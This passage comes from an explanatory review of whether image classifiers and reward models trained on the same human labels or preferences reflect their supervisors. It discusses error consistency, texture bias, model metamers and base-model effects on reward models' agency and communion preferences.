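*Unequal accuracy* limits how high κ can go. If A is right on 90% of inputs and B on 70%, then on at least 20% of inputs one is right and the other wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.66, so κ cannot exceed 0.14 / 0.34, or about 0.41, even if B gets wrong every input that A does. Low consistency between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, dealt with this by mostly comparing image classifiers with accuracy between 74% and 78%.

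*Tuning* is harder to hold constant. A learning rate that suits one architecture may suit another badly, so using the same settings for both can handicap one. Tuning each separately avoids this, but then both the settings and the architecture differ, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge is true of their own comparisons. They also compared models with the same architecture but different settings, which gives some idea of how much difference tuning alone can make. Even Meding and colleagues had to train their alternative architecture with batches of 64 photos instead of 256 because of hardware limits. An extra difference would normally make two networks less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why they found so little effect.

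*Model size* often changes along with architecture. Training a small and a large version of each design helps to separate the two.

When a developer swaps one base model for another, the change usually affects both the pretraining data and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into the pieces a language model processes). Zhong and colleagues could attribute differences to size because they pretrained every BERT model themselves in the same way. Few researchers can afford to do that with today's large models.

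These confounds make it hard to attribute differences between the models to architecture. They do much less to support the reflection claim, since a tokenizer or a pretraining corpus is not part of the raters' feedback either. The claim is easier to defend if the two models did not really learn from the same examples. For instance, one model may cut off long inputs that the other reads in full, and so receive a label without the sentence that justified it.

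### When one model has chosen the examples

The choice of examples can also favour one of the models. In active learning, a model picks the examples for people to label next, often those it is least sure about. This can save money on labelling, but it fits the dataset to that model's weaknesses.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains on examples selected by a different model. They used three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine (an older method that draws a boundary between classes), a convolutional network, and an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word). Each selected training examples from the same pool, and each then trained on the others' selections. In one test on film reviews, the LSTM reached 67.2% accuracy with randomly drawn examples, 67.0% with its own selections, 65.8%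 with the convolutional network's, and 65.1% with the support vector machine's.

Across all the tabulated text classification results, inherited datasets beat random ones only 37.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% when a model used its own choices. Inherited datasets did consistently better than random ones at finding names in text, but beating random examples is a modest standard. On one of the same name-finding datasets, *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that neither BERT nor ELECTRA, two language models of similar size, could replace the other in choosing examples.

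Transfer works better between more similar models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested 72 transfers among BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Examples inherited from another model were significantly worse than random ones in 17 cases and better in 40. Without the results from the first 500 labels, the numbers were 5 and 56. The selection method mattered a great deal, as 11 of the 17 failures came from choosing the examples with the most uncertain predictions.

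Results for newer language models are mixed. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) reports that examples selected with a small Qwen model substantially improved larger models from the ChatGLM and Llama families. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), a selection made with Qwen gave a Llama model no advantage over the comparison method until the researchers recalculated the value of each example on Llama. *InstructDiff* (2026) reports that the best subsets vary significantly between model families, and even models in the same family shared only 60–64% of their selections.

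A selected subset can bias a comparison of architectures even if it helps both models, because it may help one more than the other. Preference data can introduce the same bias when one of the models being compared wrote the answers. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes training LLaVA and Qwen, two models that process images and text, on preference pairs generated by each. Both sets helped both models, but pairs tended to work best for the model that had produced them. Drawing the subset at random from material that neither model selected or wrote avoids this bias. If that isn't possible, the researcher can have each model choose a subset and train both models on both subsets.

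### What divergence and agreement can prove

A difference between A and B that exceeds the seed baseline refutes the strict reflection claim but doesn't show which model is closer to the supervisors. To find out, the researcher has to ask the supervisors about the inputs on which A and B differ, and check the existing labels. One of the BERT researchers checked labels without knowing which group each input came from. He judged 66% of the labels to be correct where LARGE reliably did worse than MINI, compared with 86% elsewhere. So some of the larger model's "errors" were mismatches with doubtful labels.

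Agreement between A and B may come from a shared bias, like the lean towards colour in AlexNet and ResNet-50, rather than from the supervisors. It also doesn't prove that the models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that use different methods and always return the same list. In their tests on altered photos, convolutional networks agreed with one another much more than with people.

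A better test also measures how far each model agrees with the supervisors. Error consistency can't measure this if the supervisors' own answers define what is right, because the supervisors then have perfect accuracy, and κ between them and any imperfect model is zero by definition. The researcher can instead apply Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves, or take the right answers from another source. She also needs to know how often the supervisors agree with one another, since a model can hardly be expected to match them more closely than that.

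## Image classifiers trained on the same labels

Image classifiers are the easiest models to compare with one another and with people. Their labels are names that people gave to photos, and a dataset such as ImageNet stays the same for years, so different research groups can train on identical labels. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, and its validation set has another 50,000. Researchers can train a network on it from random weights, so they can change the architecture without also changing a base model and what it had already learned.

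People can also classify an image in a fraction of a second, so a researcher can test the error form of the reflection claim by checking whether people and models get the same images wrong. However, the people tested aren't the ones who labelled ImageNet. Meding and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation photos are mislabelled.

### Errors that networks share and people do not

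Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people in each of three tests. The tests used line drawings, black silhouettes, and photos of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 categories into the same 16.

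In all three tests, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The networks' error consistency averaged between 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the test. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 were the most similar pair, at 0.79, although they have different numbers of layers (121 and 18) and connect them differently.

Agreement between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the swapped textures. On the swapped textures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

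People classified the silhouettes correctly 75% of the time on average, and the networks 54%. So a typical network was wrong where a typical person was right on at least 21% of the images. This is evidence against the error form, although a defender could answer that ImageNet's labellers labelled ordinary photos, so they had no chance to teach the networks about silhouettes. On ordinary photos, people and networks both chose the right category out of 16 about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

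If the networks' shared errors don't come from the way people see, they must come from something else the networks have in common. All 16 used convolution and learned from the same photos through similar training methods.

### Photos that every network gets right or wrong

Meding and colleagues traced much of the agreement to differences in how hard the photos were. They compared 13 networks, mostly variants of ResNet-18, whose average accuracy on the validation photos was 69%. If the photos had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on fewer than 1% of the photos. Instead, all 13 were right on 48.2% and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. Differences between the networks could appear only on the remaining 37.5%.

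They then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a highly compressed network, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the photos, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. Some of these models had learned from other data or partly without labels, so this is not a clean test of shared labels. But if models with different training still succeed and fail on the same photos, their agreement is weak evidence that they learned the same thing from ImageNet's labels.

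People who saw one photo that every network had classified correctly and one that every network had missed could pick the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. In a follow-up, eight people judged whether photos had a clear main category. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on photos judged to have one and 37% on photos judged not to. Many of the photos that every network missed show several objects, but ImageNet gives each photo only one label. If a network outputs "cup" for a photo of a cup on a desk and the label is "desk", the error comes mostly from the label. The labelling scheme therefore explains some of the failures that networks share.

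### Networks that differ only by chance

Meding and colleagues varied the training of their base network, and its error consistency (κ) with the resulting networks stayed at around 0.7 whatever they changed. At that κ, if two networks are each 69% accurate, one is still right and the other wrong on about 13% of photos, or some 6,400 of the 50,000.

Random variation from graphics processors had about as large an effect as a new architecture. This means that chance alone can change a network's results on thousands of photos, not that architecture hardly matters. Whether the differences come from architecture or chance, the shared labels can't explain them, so the strict form of the reflection claim is false.

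Networks trained on the same labels can also differ internally. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks had similar accuracy but substantially different internal representations, especially in the middle and later layers.

Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture and training*, looked for differences in behaviour using three tasks: sorting objects into 16 categories, recognising digits, and judging which way a striped pattern leans. For each task, they trained as many copies of each of several architectures as there were human participants (36, 60 and 20), changing only the starting weights. All the copies reached similar accuracy on the validation data.

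On new images, the copies differed substantially in accuracy, confidence, response time and response bias (a tendency to favour certain answers). Some copies were reliably better than others, and some kept the same bias throughout. The average image-by-image correlation between two copies' responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the measure. These results come from a conference abstract that does not break down the range, but they suggest that a single training run is a poor guide to how an architecture behaves.

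The workshop paper *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* (2025) compared copies of three architectures with 60 people on digit recognition. Certain copies consistently resembled certain people. A copy that matched someone's pattern of accuracy also tended to match that person's confidence and response times. Using these matches improved predictions of individuals' responses.

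The copies differed only in their starting weights, so one person's labels can't explain why one copy resembled that person more than another copy did. Some of a model's resemblance to its supervisor may be a coincidence, so anyone testing whether the model reflects its supervisor should also compare it with people who labelled nothing.

### Texture instead of shape

Chance differences tend to cancel out over many training runs, but a tendency that nearly all networks share does not. The best-known such tendency in image classifiers is texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with images such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. People usually called this a knife, while networks trained on ImageNet usually called it an elephant. ImageNet's labellers had named objects,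 which people generally recognise by shape, so the networks had acquired a tendency that the labellers presumably did not have.

Researchers measure shape bias using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the percentage of answers matching the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. In one test by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50's answer matched the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Its answer matched neither on the other 40%.

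Architecture made some difference. With standard training, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% and VGG16, another convolutional network, only 11.2%. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weighs nearby parts of an image by their position and content, changed the shape bias very little, from 23.2% to 20.2% with the same training settings. Three versions of CORnet ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. All of these networks relied on texture more often than shape.

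The networks could still detect shape. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the outputs of AlexNet's convolutional layers, it identified an image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6%. Shape was harder to identify from the later layers that produce the network's answer.

### How far the photos are to blame

ImageNet may be partly responsible for texture bias, because texture can help predict its labels. The dataset contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, so learning about fur helps a network tell them apart.

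Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution did not prevent them from learning shape.

They also changed how the training program prepared ImageNet photos for ResNet-50. Developers commonly crop each photo at random during training, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop may show a patch of fur without the outline of the dog. Larger crops, along with random changes to colour, blur and noise, made shape a more reliable clue. The changes below are cumulative:

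| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photo | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortions | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The total increase of about 43 percentage points is much larger than the 17-point gap between AlexNet and VGG16. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter more than architecture. The drop in accuracy also supports the reply, because a developer who chose a network by its ImageNet score would get one that relies on texture.

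The data consist of photos and human labels, and only the photos changed between rows of the table. The training program cropped and distorted the photos automatically, and it kept the label "dog" on patches that no labeller had ever seen on their own. So the experiment supports the view that data are the main cause of texture bias, but it counts against the view that human labels are the main cause.

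The people who chose ImageNet's photos and categories made texture useful by including so many breeds of dog. A defender could count them as supervisors, but the networks' reliance on texture is still a side effect of that choice and doesn't reflect how those people recognise a dog.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks' errors. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one trained on a version with textures taken from paintings. The two agreed much less than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on the original photos. Architecture mattered more when it was very restrictive. ResNet-50 agreed much less with BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of an image, than with a vision transformer.

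The same researchers also had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photos, then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the same photos with the new labels. This model was no better at recognising distorted images than one trained on the original labels, although CLIP itself was very good at this. CLIP's labels presumably matched the originals on many photos, so the change was fairly small, and the result is weak evidence about behaviour other than robustness. Still, the experiment is one of the few that test labels separately from the rest of the data.

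### Vision transformers

Local attention had little effect on texture bias, but vision transformers can attend to the whole image. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with a ResNet trained on the same two ImageNet datasets. The transformers had a higher shape bias on images with swapped textures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues also found a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in most standard convolutional networks, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of ResNet.

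Whether the transformers' errors were more like people's than the ResNet's were depends on which of Tuli and colleagues' three measures is used. The transformers were closer to people in which images they got wrong (error consistency) and in how their errors were spread across the 16 true categories, for example whether they had particular trouble with cars. The ResNet was closer on the third measure, which also considers what each category was mistaken for. This measure covers all 240 ways to mistake one category for another, so it distinguishes calling a car a truck from calling it a dog, which is a less human mistake.

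Tuli and colleagues then trained the smallest transformer and the ResNet further on distorted photos, much as Hermann and colleagues had done. Both networks came to rely more on shape, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's by two of the three measures, and the transformer's didn't change significantly. A developer can therefore correct the best-known difference from human vision without making a network's other mistakes more like people's.

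On sketches, vision transformers also made much the same errors as other networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and found that most made similar errors, whatever their architecture, while people formed a separate group with their own similar errors. The exceptions were some models trained on far more data, a few of which made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

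### Model metamers

Earlier studies chose their test images in advance, so they could only find differences that those images revealed. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used each model to create its own test images. These images, called model metamers, produce nearly the same activity in the model as a given photo but can look completely different to a person.

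To make one, the researchers show a model a photo, perhaps of a dog, and record the numbers in one of its layers. They then start with random noise and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjust the pixels step by step until the new image produces nearly the same numbers in that layer. Later layers work from these numbers, so the model classifies the new image as a dog too. The researchers keep only the images that the model classifies the same way as the original photo and whose numbers in that layer match the original's far more closely than two random photos' numbers match each other.

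People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from the early layers of standard networks, but their accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6%) for those made from the latest layers. Many of these images looked like noise. The same happened with networks that had learned their representations without labels. Metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were just as hard to recognise, so texture bias does not explain the result.

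The researchers also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to other models as well. So networks that make very similar errors on sketches and silhouettes can still classify images differently when those images are generated from one network's internal activations. Across all the models, the metamers that were hard for other networks to recognise were also hard for people.

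If a network trained on human labels classifies noise as a dog, but people and other networks trained on the same labels don't, the labels alone can't explain the error. The architecture may not explain it either. Changing a network's starting weights substantially alters its internal representations, so some metamers may be specific to a single training run. These images are also produced by a deliberate search, and a classifier may never encounter one in ordinary use.

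People may have private metamers too, which nobody can generate without access to the workings of a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every system that recognises objects must have them, because changing how they trained the networks reduced the problem. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training photos in small ways designed to fool the network and teaches it to give the original label anyway. The resulting metamers were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photos.

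## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

A reward model usually starts from a language model that already assigns higher probabilities to some words than to others, unlike an image classifier trained from random weights. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can therefore differ because of what their base models learned earlier.

The "LOVE" and "freedom" pair from the opening example may be a case of this, but it is only one pair of models answering one question. In a follow-up paper published at the peer-reviewed conference ICLR 2026, Christian and colleagues tested whether the pair fits a wider pattern and whether the base models are the cause.

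### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers who choose the answers for a reward model to score can only find preferences they thought to look for. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues avoided this with a method they call exhaustive token search. They scored every token in the model's fixed vocabulary as the answer to a question, then sorted the scores to find the best and worst one-token answers. Tokens include whole words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma about 256,000. The search is practical only because each answer is a single token. Two-token answers would require about 16 billion scores for Llama 3.

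The two models' full rankings differed at the bottom as well as the top. The Gemma-based model ranked "sonder" near the top, a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It ranked words for violence and abuse, slurs and profanities at the bottom. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse".

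### Agency and communion in ten public models

The follow-up paper measured such differences using word lists from psychology. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". *Communion* words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The published lists contain stems like "achiev", which covers words such as "achieve" and "achievement". The researchers wrote out the endings by hand because an automatic search would have counted "winter" as a form of "win".

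The researchers tested ten public reward models from RewardBench, a leaderboard that ranks reward models by how often they prefer the better of two answers. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Each model scored the words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst. The researchers then compared the median ranks of agency and communion words, because ranks, unlike raw scores, can be compared between models.

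On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave words like "success" high scores would do so whatever the question was.

Christian and colleagues describe the differences as medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.40 would mean that they overlap a great deal, and a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61 times in 100.

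The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and zero for the Gemma-based models.

A second set of word lists covered five moral themes. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks less like a value than a general tendency to rank certain words higher. The evidence for agency and communion is stronger.

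Even there, the survey can't establish the cause. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the Llama-based ones have between 3 and 8 billion. The models also come from several developers who didn't all use the same preference data.

### What the 27% figure measures

The follow-up paper also compares token rankings across all 45 pairs of the ten models. Some pairs rank the tokens more similarly than others, and the paper reports that whether two models share a base model accounts for about 27% of the variance in these differences. This figure does not measure how much of a reward model's values come from its base model.

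The figure also depends on treating the base model as the only explanation. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues considered four factors: base model, developer, number of parameters and RewardBench rank. Each was significantly associated with similarity on its own. In a regression combining all four, RewardBench rank accounted for almost all of the association, and base model was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). A regression with just rank and base model explained 80% of the variance, with coefficients of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model.

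It makes sense that rank predicts similarity, because models that do well on the same test have to agree on much of it. Rank and base model also overlapped in this sample. The Gemma-based models were 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 31st on the leaderboard, and all the Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th. Ten models are too few to separate the two explanations reliably, so the 27% is closer to an upper limit on the base model's contribution in this analysis than to an estimate of it.

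### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they start from should already show it. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on negative questions.

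The same pattern appeared both in the pretrained version of each model and in the version its developer later tuned to follow instructions, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source of the difference.

The researchers also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. In the ideal result of RLHF, a starting model π₁ and a reward r produce a new model π₂:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

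Here π(y|x) is the probability a model gives to answer y after prompt x, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Developers know π₁ and r and want π₂. But the formula also works backwards. Given any two language models, taking logarithms yields the reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(x, y) = c(x) + (1/β) · ln[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

The paper prints β in place of 1/β, which changes only the scale. The term c(x) equals ln Z(x) / β. It depends only on the prompt, and preference pairs don't determine such constants, so the researchers could ignore it.

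Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 10%, while Llama answers "Love" 15% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. With β = 1 and the constant left out, "Freedom" gets a reward of ln(0.40 / 0.10), or 1.39, and "Love" gets ln(0.15 / 0.60), or −1.39. These rewards describe the difference between the two language models in the same terms as a reward model, which is useful even if nobody trains Gemma into Llama. A reward model with this gap would predict that people choose "Freedom" over "Love" 94 times in 100.

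The raw log ratio can give a high reward to text that both models almost never produce. If Gemma gives a code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the fragment gets a reward of 6.9, far above that of "Freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores about 0.35 and the code fragment almost zero.

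The researchers tested the weighted ratio on a difference they had created themselves. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "tradition", and compared it with the original. The weighted ratio was one of the few measures, out of eight candidates, that reliably ranked all ten words at the top.

For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring of the 85,517 shared tokens was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. Not all the top tokens concern values, since the next two were "That" and "Un". But the researchers had not designed the method to look for agency or communion, so it is striking that the same two words were at opposite ends of the list.

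"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with size, which would be unexpected if larger models were simply becoming more alike. However, the weighted measure also grows when a model becomes more confident in the answer it already favours, so a larger gap could reflect greater confidence rather than more different answers. All 21 comparisons used the same question, about the greatest thing ever.

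### The same pairs for Llama and Gemma

To see what happens when the preference data are held constant, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used two passes over the data and the same loss, learning rate and batch size for both base models. They trained one Llama model and one Gemma model on Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. During training, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it.

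On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The ranks of agency and communion words levelled off about a third of the way through training, but a gap between the models remained.

Training on the preference pairs brought the models closer together, but each kept some of its initial preferences to the end. Between the first and last saved copies, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

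The final gap shrank with more pairs, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely closed it. Which of the two collections the pairs came from made little difference. On this dimension, the base model seems mostly to have determined what a small dataset did not, and more labels of the same kind could determine it instead.

The models that saw more pairs also trained for longer. Two passes through 13,000 pairs in batches of 16 take about 1,600 weight updates, while two passes through 106,000 take about 13,000. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the smaller gap, because on Skywork the gap stopped shrinking well before training ended. New pairs seem to have narrowed the gap when more steps on the old ones did not.

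The researchers fixed the random seeds, so the runs are reproducible, but the experiment doesn't show how much the gap would vary with different seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the difference, which also appeared in the public models and in the language models themselves. It is more likely to have affected the exact number of pairs needed to close the gap. Identical settings may also suit one base model better than the other, in which case slow learning could be mistaken for a persistent preference.

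### Where 100,000 pairs were not enough

The researchers repeated the experiment with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. On Skywork, the gap between it and the others did not narrow, and may have widened slightly. Even with the largest set of about 106,000 pairs, it still differed from both. So the figure of 100,000 pairs applies to one combination of models and one pair of word lists, and isn't a general amount of feedback that removes a base model's influence.

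Another exception is a pair of public reward models known as GRMs, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. Both were trained on a mixture of about 632,000 preference pairs and then on Skywork, yet they still differed strikingly over agency and communion. Unusually, their training kept the part of the base model that predicts words and penalized the models for losing the ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may have preserved more of the base models' leanings, but they didn't train the same models without the penalty to test this.

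The "LOVE" and "freedom" models from the opening example are these two GRMs. The example is therefore less typical than it seemed, because the developers used a method designed to keep some of what the base models had learned. It also shows that more feedback does not always outweigh the effect of the training method.

### What changes with the base model

Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differ in size, instruction tuning, pretraining text, tokenizer and architecture, so the controlled experiment can't show which of these differences affects the reward model.

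Reward models trained on the same preferences can differ in accuracy depending on their base model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same set of human preferences, HelpSteer2, and chose a learning rate for each model separately. Replacing Llama 3 with the best base model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

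They also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built on the version that was only pretrained scored 72.9 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the right answer. One built on a version with added instruction tuning scored 84.2. On the safety questions, the scores were 64.7 and 84.9. Both versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so these can't explain the gap. A model's earlier training can therefore matter a great deal even when the architecture is the same, though the differences in scores may not carry over to agency and communion, where there is no right answer.

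The choice of base model also matters in practice because many developers build on the same family of models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that about half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 were based on Llama 3 models. Agreement among those reward models could easily come from Llama rather than from the people who labelled their data.

The other main limit is that the answers are short. An assistant seldom replies in one word, and two reward models that rank "freedom" and "love" differently might still prefer the same letter of condolence. The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using a technique that researchers had developed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. Christian and colleagues report that these longer answers showed the same general patterns. That is encouraging, but a string of tokens optimised for a high score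 is still very different from ordinary prose.

Ranks also leave out information that affects an assistant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different assistants, because training also depends on the size of the score differences.

### Human text that is not feedback

The reflection claim is about a model's supervisors. Llama's leaning towards freedom may reflect the people who wrote much of its pretraining text, but that would not support the claim, because those writers never saw the model's answers or said which was better.

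What people write about is also a poor guide to what they prefer. A newspaper may print the word "war" every day without favouring war. Pretraining text shows which words tend to follow which, and the developer chooses the text. A rater's choice between two answers at least reflects a judgement, although instructions and mistaken beliefs can influence it.

In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so the researchers corrected for how positive each word was. The effect remained significant in five of the ten models when words were scored as answers for "the greatest thing ever", and in eight for "the worst thing ever". The researchers suspect that the base models' word probabilities influence the scores. Raters might also prefer plain words,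 but that would not obviously explain why common words scored higher as answers for "the worst thing ever".

A developer could remove a leaning that comes from the raters by hiring different raters or rewriting their instructions. If the leaning comes from pretraining, it would persist with new raters unless the developer changed the base model or collected enough feedback on that particular point to override it. The broader claim that AI models reflect human beings may still be true, but it doesn't distinguish the raters from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

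### Assistants with different base models

Christian and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train assistants. The closest evidence on that stage comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They varied both the base model and the feedback, as a test of the main-cause form of the reflection claim requires. Their base models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each on two feedback datasets with two methods, direct preference optimization and PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm), making eight combinations.

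The test was about tact. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's rating out of five stars and chooses what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind often describe a one-star cake with a phrase like "not amazing". The researchers fitted a mathematical model from psychology that explains such choices by the weights speakers place on giving information, making the listener feel good, and managing how they themselves come across.

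Qwen put more weight on information and less on how it came across than Llama did, whichever dataset and method the researchers used. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, also moved both models further towards information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, generally moved them further towards the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the Qwen and Llama profiles had not converged by the end.

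Murthy and colleagues deliberately chose two very different datasets, which should have given feedback a good chance to outweigh the base model, yet the base models' profiles remained distinct. However, they say only that the base model "may have an outsized impact", and they don't divide the variance between base model and feedback. The training was also short, at one pass through the preference data. With PPO, the same ready-made reward model scored the answers in every run, so the choice of dataset had less opportunity to affect the results. One of the two datasets, UltraFeedback, is synthetic, so half the comparison doesn't test human feedback.

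The psychological model also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. PPO did make the models similar on this measure, bringing all four of its combinations to about 0.7. With direct preference optimization, Qwen went almost to 1, while Llama stayed more balanced.

Labels had a larger effect in more recent work. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied the share of examples that matched each group's majority answer from 0% to 100%. Depending on that share, a Llama model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, where 0.5 means equal agreement with both parties.

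All three base models tended to exaggerate whichever side was in the majority. The degree of exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the base model, which counts against treating the base model as the dominant influence everywhere. The result also depends on how strong the labels are. Going from 0% to 100% reverses every answer, and the test questions were rewordings of ones covered in training. On questions not covered in training, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and shifting the mixture below about 30% or above about 70% had little further effect.

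The same experiments suggest why comparisons may fail to remove an existing leaning. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama models a political preference, then trained them further on an even mix of answers. Training the models to copy the answers directly removed the preference. Direct preference optimization left them close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to the middle. Direct preference optimization isn't the same as training a reward model, and the researchers had created these preferences rather than finding them in a pretrained model. Even so, the result fits with the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on Skywork, where the comparisons moved both models without erasing the influence of their starting points.

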